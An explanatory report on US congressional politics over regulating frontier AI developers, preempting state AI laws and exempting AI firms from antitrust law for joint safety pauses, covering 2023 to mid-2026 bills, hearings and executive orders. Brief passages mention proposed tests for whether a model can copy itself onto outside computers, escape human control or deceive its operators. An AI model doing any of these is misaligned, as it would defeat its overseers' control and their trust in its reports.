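# The politics of regulating frontier AI developers and exempting AI firms from antitrust law in the United States

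## How Congress makes rules for an industry, and what antitrust law forbids

Since 2023, the United States Congress has debated what duties federal law should place on the companies that build the most capable AI models. A related but narrower question is whether those companies may share information about risks, or agree to slow down, without breaking antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses. By December 2026, bills addressed both questions, and neither issue splits strictly along party lines.

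Several of the bills define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train these models. Bills often add a revenue or spending threshold so that the heavier duties apply only to the largest developers.

Congressional procedure gives opponents many chances to stop a bill that would regulate AI developers or exempt them from antitrust law. Without new legislation, what the companies can do depends mostly on the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890.

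### The path of a bill

A bill often begins as a discussion draft, text that a member or committee publishes for comment before introducing it. The draft has no legal standing, so companies, state officials and advocacy groups can object while the sponsor can still change the wording with little political damage. Anyone, including a company, may write a draft, but only a member of the House or Senate may introduce a bill, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office. A bill must pass within the two-year Congress in which it is introduced, or its sponsors must start again. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027.

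After a bill is introduced, it goes to committee. In the House, the Speaker refers it to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it, and each committee may work only on its own part. The Senate nearly always refers it to a single committee, the one that handles the bill's main subject. Four committees have strong claims to AI bills. House Energy and Commerce and the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation oversee interstate commerce and consumer protection, which covers most duties that Congress might place on a developer. The House and Senate Judiciary committees oversee antitrust law. A House bill that both required safety tests and exempted companies from antitrust law would therefore normally go to two committees, and the chair of either could hold it up. When sponsors decide how to divide the subject between bills, they are partly choosing which chairs could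 block each one.

Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and the chair decides which ones get attention. Invited witnesses argue for and against a bill at a hearing. In a markup, members amend the text and vote on whether to report it, which means recommending it to the full chamber. Chairs rarely call a markup unless they expect to win that vote. A reported bill may still go no further.

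The House has 435 seats, so 218 votes pass a bill when every seat is filled and every member votes. Majority-party leaders control which bills reach the floor. They can bring up a bill under "suspension of the rules", with 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, but the bill then needs two thirds of those voting, or 290 votes at full attendance. They send more contentious bills to the Rules Committee, where the majority party outnumbers the minority nine to four. The committee writes a special rule that sets how long debate lasts and which amendments members may offer, and the House votes on that rule before it takes up the bill. A bill with 218 supporters can therefore wait indefinitely if the leadership does not want it on the floor.

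No Senate rule allows a simple majority to end debate on a bill, so senators who oppose one can keep debate open or threaten to, a tactic called the filibuster. The Senate can end debate through a process called cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If three fifths of the Senate (usually 60 senators) agree, at most 30 more hours of consideration follow, and final passage then takes only a simple majority. The Senate often has to go through the same process just to take up a bill, so a single senator's objection, known as a hold, can force Senate leaders to use days of floor time. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so a contested AI bill needs votes from both.

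Both chambers must pass identical text. They settle differences by sending amendments back and forth or by appointing a conference committee to negotiate a compromise, which neither chamber may then amend. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators at full attendance. Overrides rarely succeed, so sponsors usually try to settle the President's objections beforehand.

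These hurdles make the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, attractive to sponsors of AI measures. Congress has passed one every year for more than sixty years, and few members want to explain a vote against it. A sponsor who gets an AI measure into the NDAA needs no separate floor slot or coalition of 60 senators. Senators may usually offer amendments unrelated to a bill, and although the House generally requires amendments to stick to the subject, a special rule can waive that requirement. Once negotiators settle the final text, members must accept or reject it as a whole. But a few negotiators can also drop a measure late and quietly, and the President can veto the bill. President Trump did so in December 2020, partly because Congress had not used the NDAA to repeal Section 230, the statute that shields internet platforms from liability for what their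 users post. Both chambers overrode the veto.

### When federal law displaces state law

Many AI bills contain a clause on preemption, the principle that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. This principle comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by stating in a statute which ones it overrides, or implicitly, when courts infer that intent from the statute's structure and purpose (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Preemption*, 2019).

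Medical devices are an example. Federal law specifies the labels they must carry and, according to the LSU Law Center's *Federal Preemption*, limits what a state may add without permission from the Food and Drug Administration. A state legislature that wanted an extra warning on pacemakers could not simply require one. Manufacturers can therefore use a single label nationwide, but patients in that state get only the protection the federal label provides.

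When Congress regulates an industry, it can set a federal minimum and let states go further. It can also preempt state laws without replacing them with a federal rule, which leaves the subject unregulated. Between these extremes, the effect on state laws depends almost entirely on how the preemption clause is worded. A clause overriding state laws "related to" AI would displace far more than a clause overriding only state testing requirements for frontier models.

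### What the Sherman Act forbids

Antitrust law restricts what companies may do together even when Congress has passed no AI statute. Its core is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court decided long ago that the Act prohibits only unreasonable restraints, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, explains in its guide to the statutes. Taken literally, the Act's words would forbid even an ordinary business partnership. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that decides alone to delay a product does not violate it.

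Courts apply one of two tests to agreements between competitors. Some agreements are illegal per se, including plain agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or rig bids. According to an FTC speech on the doctrine, once the plaintiff proves that such an agreement existed, the court rules against the defendants without considering its actual effects or their reasons for making it. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their harms and benefits to competition. If two AI companies agreed on a common subscription price, they would face the per se rule. If they jointly wrote a test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and they would have a good chance of winning.

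An agreement to slow down is much harder to classify. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Nicholas Felstead (2026) observes that a joint pause looks, on its face, like an output restriction, in which rivals agree to halt work on new models and keep them off the market. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn such restrictions per se. The Court applied the rule of reason in that case because a sports league cannot offer a product at all unless its members agree on some things, but it still ruled against the NCAA.

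The legal risk also depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead analyzes a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, other developers stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct pact, though one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. The risk is highest if the companies bind themselves to one another. The commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating that would make a pause hold are also the evidence a plaintiff would use to prove an agreement.

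Even if a court applied the rule of reason, the companies might still lose, because the court would count only benefits to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Companies that pause could not safely rely on the argument that racing is dangerous; they would need to show something like a better product or a more efficient market. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not customers, but this is a guess about how judges would rule, and a company's lawyers have to base their advice on existing precedents.

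### Who can bring a case, and what it costs to lose

Four kinds of plaintiff can act against an unlawful agreement, two of them federal agencies. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division can bring civil suits or criminal prosecutions, though it generally prosecutes only clear and intentional violations such as price-fixing. According to the FTC, the maximum criminal penalties are a $100 million fine for a corporation, and a $1 million fine and ten years in prison for an individual. The corporate fine can rise above that limit to twice what the conspirators gained or their victims lost. The FTC brings civil cases under its own statute, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and covers everything the Sherman Act does.

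State attorneys general can sue under federal antitrust law in the position of a private party, as *A Primer On Antitrust Law Fundamentals* notes, and in most states they can also sue under the state's own antitrust statutes. The law firm HeplerBroom's *Antitrust 2026 Federal Mixed Signals State Ascendancy and Global Complexity* (2026) describes the states as "independent power centers" that no longer simply follow federal cases.

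Private plaintiffs are the hardest to predict. The Clayton Act of 1914 lets anyone harmed by a violation sue for triple damages and a court order stopping the conduct. If an agreement cost customers $200 million, the companies would owe $600 million. AI services have many millions of subscribers, so even a small loss for each could add up to a very large claim. In September 2026 a private suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of illegally coordinating a slowdown, as Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported.

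### Exemption, guidance and review letters

Companies that want to cooperate can ask the government for several forms of reassurance, which differ mainly in who can still sue afterwards.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Who can still sue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antitrust exemption | Congress, by statute | Courts, and therefore federal enforcers and anyone suing under federal antitrust law | Plaintiffs using state antitrust law, unless the statute overrides that too |
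| Agency guidance | The Justice Department and the FTC | No court and no plaintiff; it describes the agencies' own approach | Private plaintiffs, states, and the agencies themselves if they change their minds |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department, at a company's request | No court and no plaintiff; it records the Department's present intentions | Private plaintiffs, states, the FTC, and the Department if its intentions change |

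An exemption is a statutory declaration that specified conduct does not violate antitrust law. Congress has written special antitrust statutes for specific fields, including soft drinks and local government (Congressional Research Service, *General Overview of United States Antitrust Law*, 2001). The nearest precedent for AI is probably the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaching antitrust law. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests it as a model for sharing information on the risks of frontier models. The act covers information sharing but not joint delays, while a July 2026 bill would cover both.

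Congress can also reduce antitrust liability without granting an exemption. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of triple damages. Joint safety testing could plausibly qualify, but a pause could not, because the statute excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending it to allow restrictions that are tied to a specific danger, limited in time, and subject to review.

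Agencies can issue and withdraw guidance more quickly. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration among competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. In February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into new guidance, with comments due by 24 April, and in July they were still working on it, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's antitrust pages.

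A business review letter states only whether the Justice Department currently intends to challenge a specific proposal. The Department has no authority to give private parties advisory opinions, according to its *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*. In January 2013, for instance, it wrote that it had "no present intention" of challenging a joint venture that would become the only provider of flight support services at a Connecticut airport. The Department issued more than 150 such letters between 1991 and 2021, then let the programme lapse until 8 July 2026, when an official announced its return, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026). The law firm doubts that an understaffed division will answer quickly.

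The speed of a business review matters more for AI than for most industries, because the models that prompted a request could be out of date before the answer arrived. The Justice Department's *What Is A Business Review?* gives a target of 60 to 90 days for joint ventures and information exchanges, provided that applicants submit a long list of material at the start. For a joint venture, this includes market shares, the ten largest customers, and two years of each participant's business plans for the products involved. Morrison Foerster found that replies usually took three to six months in practice. Felstead cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the length of software task an AI system can complete on its own doubles about every four months.

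### Asking Congress together

Competitors need no permission to lobby together, even for a law that would reduce competition. The rule goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961), in which trucking companies sought triple damages from a group of railroads that had run a joint publicity campaign against them. The railroads won, and lawyers now call the protection the Noerr–Pennington doctrine, after this case and a later one.

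AI companies may therefore jointly ask Congress to order every frontier developer to stop at a certain level of capability. If Congress agreed, most of the antitrust problem would disappear because, as Felstead points out, obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. But the doctrine does not protect a private agreement to start pausing while Congress decides. The more firmly Congress regulates the pace of development, the less companies need an antitrust exemption to limit it by agreement.

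### Who stands to gain or lose

Members of each party have opposing interests in these rules. Republicans who favour light regulation could gain a single national rule in place of fifty state ones, but those who prize state authority or distrust large technology companies could lose laws their own states have passed. Democrats from places where the industry is a major employer risk losing local jobs and investment if the rules are heavy, while Democrats who campaign against corporate concentration would see enforcement weakened if Congress exempted the largest companies from antitrust law. The White House is held responsible for both economic growth and national security, so it would suffer politically if regulation held American companies back or if one of their models caused a disaster.

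A White House official counted "at least five" frontier developers in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Regulation could give these developers legal certainty and protection from less careful rivals, but it could also subject them to delay, disclosure and outside inspection. Other technology firms have mixed interests. The Congressional Research Service's *Competition and Antitrust Concerns Related to Generative AI* notes that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft own the infrastructure on which models run, build models themselves, and have put billions into companies with competing ones. Start-ups have more to fear from fixed compliance costs, which burden small companies most, and from any agreement among the leading companies that shuts them out. Business lobbies such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce represent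 companies that buy AI as well as those that sell it, and their members would save money under uniform rules but pay for new liabilities.

Consumer groups could lose state protections and the right to sue that often comes with them. Labour unions have workers' jobs and conditions at stake, and state legislatures are one place they can bargain over both. Antimonopoly groups fear that any other industry with a safety argument could cite an antitrust exemption for AI firms as a precedent. AI safety groups, which believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, would gain from binding limits on the strongest models but could end up worse off if a weak federal law displaced stricter state laws.

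## From licensing proposals to the fight over state laws, 2023 to 2025

In the spring of 2023, the head of a leading AI company and senators from both parties briefly agreed that the government should license the most capable models. On 16 May, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the South Carolina Republican Lindsey Graham said nobody can simply build a nuclear power plant, and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman said yes, and agreed that a new agency should be able to take the licence away.

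John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness which rules they would write. Altman proposed an agency to license any effort above a certain level of capability, tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. One test would check whether a model can copy itself onto outside computers. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was more cautious, suggesting "licensing or registration requirements". If only registration were required, developers would have to tell the government that a model exists, but the government could not block its release by refusing a licence.

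Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed. She asked Congress to regulate risky uses of AI, such as its use in elections, rather than the underlying technology, and she saw no need for a new agency. Graham was incredulous, and most of the other senators also wanted to do more. Several said that Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Dick Durbin, the committee's Democratic chair, could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them".

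The agreement was weaker than it sounded. Kennedy warned that Congress might rush to regulate something it did not understand. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, could not picture a licensing scheme for such a broad tool. Altman told her that current models did not need licences, which were meant for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work.

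The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, went further that September. Their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), a short statement of principles, called for an independent body to license companies that build "sophisticated general-purpose" models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling. Licensed companies would have to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents. The senators also wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue. Critics of licensing, including many open-source developers and start-up investors, objected that OpenAI could easily afford a process that would keep out smaller rivals. The framework's strict conflict-of-interest rules for the new body's staff addressed part of this worry, but not the cost of a licence.

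The law blog Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year. "The only question is how soon and what?" he said of regulation at a September hearing, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. Congress never passed a licensing law. In December 2023 Hawley sought unanimous consent to pass a much smaller bill that would have denied AI companies Section 230 protection. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, which was enough to block the bill. In May 2024 a bipartisan group led by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, published an AI "roadmap" that recommended much more research spending and left regulation to the committees.

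President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the nearest thing to a federal rule, required developers to report safety tests of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That May, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

### California's SB 1047

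While Congress did not act, California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and include a way to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue developers that caused catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models because they affect national security. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

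The bill also divided Democrats. Eight of California's House Democrats asked Governor Gavin Newsom, a fellow Democrat, to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, opposed it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. IBM had made a similar argument the year before.

After the veto, the companies still faced possible state regulation because other states were writing bills. A company that had called for federal rules in order to stop a state law now had a reason to ask Congress to preempt state laws, whether or not Congress was ready to regulate.

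### The moratorium on state AI laws

Republicans won control of both chambers in the 2024 election, and in May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the party's main tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The main exceptions were for laws that made AI easier to deploy and for general laws that treated AI like other technology. The moratorium included no federal rules to replace the state ones.

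The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the AI clause and would have voted no. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill.

The sponsors chose this bill because it was moving through reconciliation, a budget procedure that rules out a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 Senate seats. But under the Byrd rule, senators can challenge any provision in a reconciliation bill that does not really concern the budget. A flat ban on state laws was clearly open to such a challenge, so Cruz, by now chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition on federal money, which let states keep regulating AI if they gave up the money. His committee's text of 5 June kept the ten-year period but linked it to $500 million in new funds for the federal broadband programme, according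 to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

This solved one problem but created another, because broadband grants matter most in rural states, many of which elect Republicans. Some critics feared that the wording would also endanger grants that states had already won. Republican senators' objections included the risk to these grants and their belief that their own states had useful AI laws (Axios, 2025).

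The moratorium had few supporters, but they were powerful. It was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Two White House advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, also backed it. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies competing with China. This argument became somewhat more urgent in June, when New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill requiring safety plans from frontier developers.

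Opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws had different reasons. Republican governors were defending their own power to make law. PBS reported that Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led a majority of them in a letter to Congress. Parents whose children had died after online harms also lobbied senators. One was Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death and said the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with impunity". Hawley, who had wanted to license AI companies in 2023, distrusted big technology firms and offered to work with Democrats to remove the clause. Most Democrats wanted to protect state consumer laws. The opponents did not have to agree on how to regulate AI, because they were only trying to keep states free to regulate it.

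Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the senator most able to bring them together. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. At the 2023 hearing she had pressed Altman about songs in the style of Garth Brooks and argued that Congress should set national privacy rules. Over the last weekend of June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws, including those on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But an exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, a phrase that a company could have used to challenge almost any child-safety law that was expensive to follow.

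Blackburn abandoned the deal on the evening of 30 June. She told MeriTalk, a government technology publication, that the text could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own on children's safety and privacy. She then offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, joined by the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins.

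The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 at about 4:30 the next morning, 1 July. The Congressional Record (2025) lists it as vote 363, and Inside Privacy names the lone opponent as Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican. The margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium, because Cruz himself voted to remove the clause, and his allies had little reason to go on record for a losing cause once the compromise had collapsed. The vote on the whole bill is a better measure. It passed later that day by 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, so losing one more senator over AI would have defeated it. The House accepted the Senate's version, without the moratorium, by 218 votes to 214 later that week.

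The vote left room for a federal law. Cantwell said it would let senators work together on a national AI framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Neither she nor Blackburn opposed preemption in principle, but both wanted federal protections first.

### Two Republican bills in September 2025

That September, Cruz and Hawley introduced bills that took nearly opposite views of what the federal government should do about AI.

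Cruz introduced the *SANDBOX Act* (2025) on 10 September. A regulatory sandbox is a programme that lets companies try out products without following some of the usual rules. Under the bill, a company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or change federal regulations that apply to its AI product. The company would have to list the risks and explain how it would reduce them.

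Suppose a company wanted to sell diagnostic software without meeting a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule. The White House office would send the application to the FDA within 14 days, and the FDA would have 90 days to decide, plus one 30-day extension. If the FDA did not reply in time, the office would presume the agency had no objection. If the FDA refused, the company could appeal to the office's director, who could overrule the agency. The director at the time was Kratsios, who had backed the moratorium.

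A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. Agencies could not penalise the company for breaking the waived rule as long as it kept to its agreement. The company would have to report any harm to consumers within 72 hours, and consumers would keep their existing rights to sue for actual damages. The office would also send Congress a yearly list of rules to repeal or amend, which would get a fast-track vote.

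The bill defines its risks narrowly. "Economic damage" means physical harm to a consumer's property or assets, so it would not cover the harm to someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI lender. The chip designer Arm was among the companies that endorsed the bill, according to *WTAS*, the Senate Commerce Committee's collection of supportive statements. Frontier developers probably had less to gain from the bill than companies in heavily regulated fields such as medicine and finance, because no federal rule specifically covered frontier models.

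Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September. It would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold from Biden's order, and the Energy Department could change that definition only with Congress's approval. Developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the department and hand over whatever it needed, including code, training data and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Nobody could release a covered system, even as open source, without complying. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

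The testers would look for signs that a system might escape human control, deceive its operators or help an enemy build weapons. They would also consider damage to civil liberties, competition and jobs, which reflected Hawley's concerns as much as those of AI safety groups. Developers had to submit to the tests, but their models did not have to pass them, so the bill stopped short of licensing. The department would report the results to the company and, within 360 days, recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. It could propose licensing, and it also had to develop options such as nationalisation in case AI far beyond human ability seemed likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

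Hawley argued that the bill was needed because the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported", according to his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025). He worried that no agency was watching AI companies, while Cruz, a fellow Republican, worried that agencies would hold them back. But neither senator's bill would have overridden state laws. The Senate sent both bills to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired, so he could decide whether Hawley's bill got a markup.

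On the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic endorsed it but said it would have preferred a federal law. Frontier developers that disliked SB 53 now had a specific reason to seek preemption.

### The defence bill and the executive order

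In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that Republican leaders were considering using the NDAA, the annual defence bill, to preempt state AI laws. Trump publicly supported the idea on 18 November. By then, AI investors had begun to fund super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums, to promote a single national rule.

Much of the July coalition came together again. Opponents included Hawley, Sanders, Florida's Republican governor Ron DeSantis, state attorneys general from both parties and most Democrats. Supporters had not agreed on a text that could win over Blackburn or Cantwell by offering federal protections in return. The NDAA also needed Democratic votes to pass the Senate, so its negotiators had good reason to avoid a fight over AI. Scalise conceded in early December that the NDAA was not the best place for the measure, and the negotiators published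 a final text without it.

On 11 December, the day after the House passed that text, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of fifty state ones. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so Trump relied on lawsuits, grants and federal agencies:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they interfered with interstate commerce.
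- The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some of the remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies would consider withholding discretionary grants from states unless they agreed not to enforce such laws while receiving the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
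- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models change truthful answers.

The broadband condition resembled the one the Senate had removed in July. States could therefore argue in court that Congress had considered this use of the money and refused to authorise it. The order criticised only one state law by name, a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. But it also told the Commerce Secretary to look for laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information, a category that could include SB 53.

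The order also instructed Sacks and Kratsios to draft a preemption law for Congress. Their proposal could not override state laws on child safety, data centres or the state's own use of AI. The child-safety exception addressed one of the objections that had defeated the moratorium, but it applied only to the draft legislation and did not limit which laws the task force could challenge.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week later, after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Two of the largest states now had safety laws for frontier developers, but Congress had not passed one.

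## The first bipartisan frontier AI bills, January to August 2026

By January 2026, Republicans who wanted to override state AI laws had failed twice, in the tax bill and the defence bill. Both times they offered almost no federal regulation in return. Over the following months, six House members, three from each party, proposed a bargain in which Congress would place safety duties on frontier developers and states would give up part of their power to regulate those companies.

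The White House made the first proposal on 20 March, when it published the legislative framework that Trump's December order required Sacks and Kratsios to prepare. It asked Congress to override state laws that place undue burdens on AI and to stop states from regulating how companies develop models. States would keep their general laws, child-protection laws and authority over where data centres go. The White House recommended federal protections for children but no mandatory tests or incident reports for frontier developers, and it advised Congress against creating a new AI regulator. California and New York already required safety plans from these developers, so the two states stood to lose those laws without a federal equivalent.

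### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had co-chaired a House task force on AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana joined them, as did Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing of new frontier models days earlier. The 269-page draft covered subjects as varied as school curricula, layoff notices and liquid cooling for computers, but most of the argument was about its first title, on frontier developers.

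The draft's text sets clear revenue thresholds, though press accounts of them differ. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $50 million in the previous calendar year. A large frontier developer is one that took in more than $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws apply their lighter duties to any company that trains a frontier model, whatever its revenue. The federal draft would therefore not have covered a well-funded lab with no revenue.

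Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model, covering its intended uses, any restrictions, and the results of risk assessments. The developer would also have 15 days to tell CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights, a loss of control over a model, or a failure of its safeguards. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours.

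Large developers would also have to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they decide that a capability is dangerous, test for it, protect their model weights, and choose whether to release a model or use it internally. A company that broke its framework would face fines of up to $1 million a day. The US Attorney General could sue to collect the fines, as could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the incident reports.

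California and New York already required most of this. The draft's larger addition was outside auditing. Twice a year, each large developer would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by CAISI, to check whether the company had obeyed the rules and whether its framework was good enough. The second check is much harder, because the draft's standard was whether the company had reduced the risks enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and nobody has a reliable way to measure either. Auditors would have strong reason to be careful, since CAISI would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models it had verified fell short of the standard. The draft also gave them strong reason to take the work, by letting people harmed by such a model sue the auditor only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury.

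The draft also protected employees and contractors who reported suspected violations of federal AI law to regulators, to Congress or to their own managers. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it had not decided within 180 days, go to federal court. The remedies included reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract or arbitration clause could waive them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California's law and a bill Illinois legislators had just passed go further in one respect by requiring developers to inform staff of their rights and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

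### The three-year bar on state laws

In exchange, no state could keep or enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. The clause covered models of every size but exempted state laws of general application, the common law, and laws about what happens after a company deploys a model.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. But the bill's text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

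This was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, but the line between development and deployment would still have been disputed in court. If a state forbade chatbots to encourage self-harm, for example, it would be regulating a product on sale, which the draft allowed. But a company that could comply only by retraining its model could argue that the state was really regulating development. The Future of Privacy Forum expected such disputes over state laws that affect how companies train, test or design a model before release.

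The timing favoured the companies. The bar on state laws would begin as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to meet their main federal duties, which were to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Both the bar and the duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

The draft would also have renewed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act through fiscal year 2035, but it did not widen that act's antitrust protection to cover other risks from frontier models.

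### Objections to the June draft

Before the draft was public, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws. ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that the bill took the current floor on state AI legislation and made it a federal ceiling. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little to justify preemption. Both groups wanted federal duties on frontier developers, so preemption had lost the sponsors some of their most likely supporters.

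Consumer groups doubted that Congress would ever replace the state AI rules it was proposing to preempt. Public Citizen objected to preempting state rules on AI development, according to Beecher Local's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception* (2026). Critics quoted in the article said that Congress had still not passed meaningful protections for children online or for consumers' data. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"* (2026) argued that the draft would let AI companies keep doing what they liked "with impunity".

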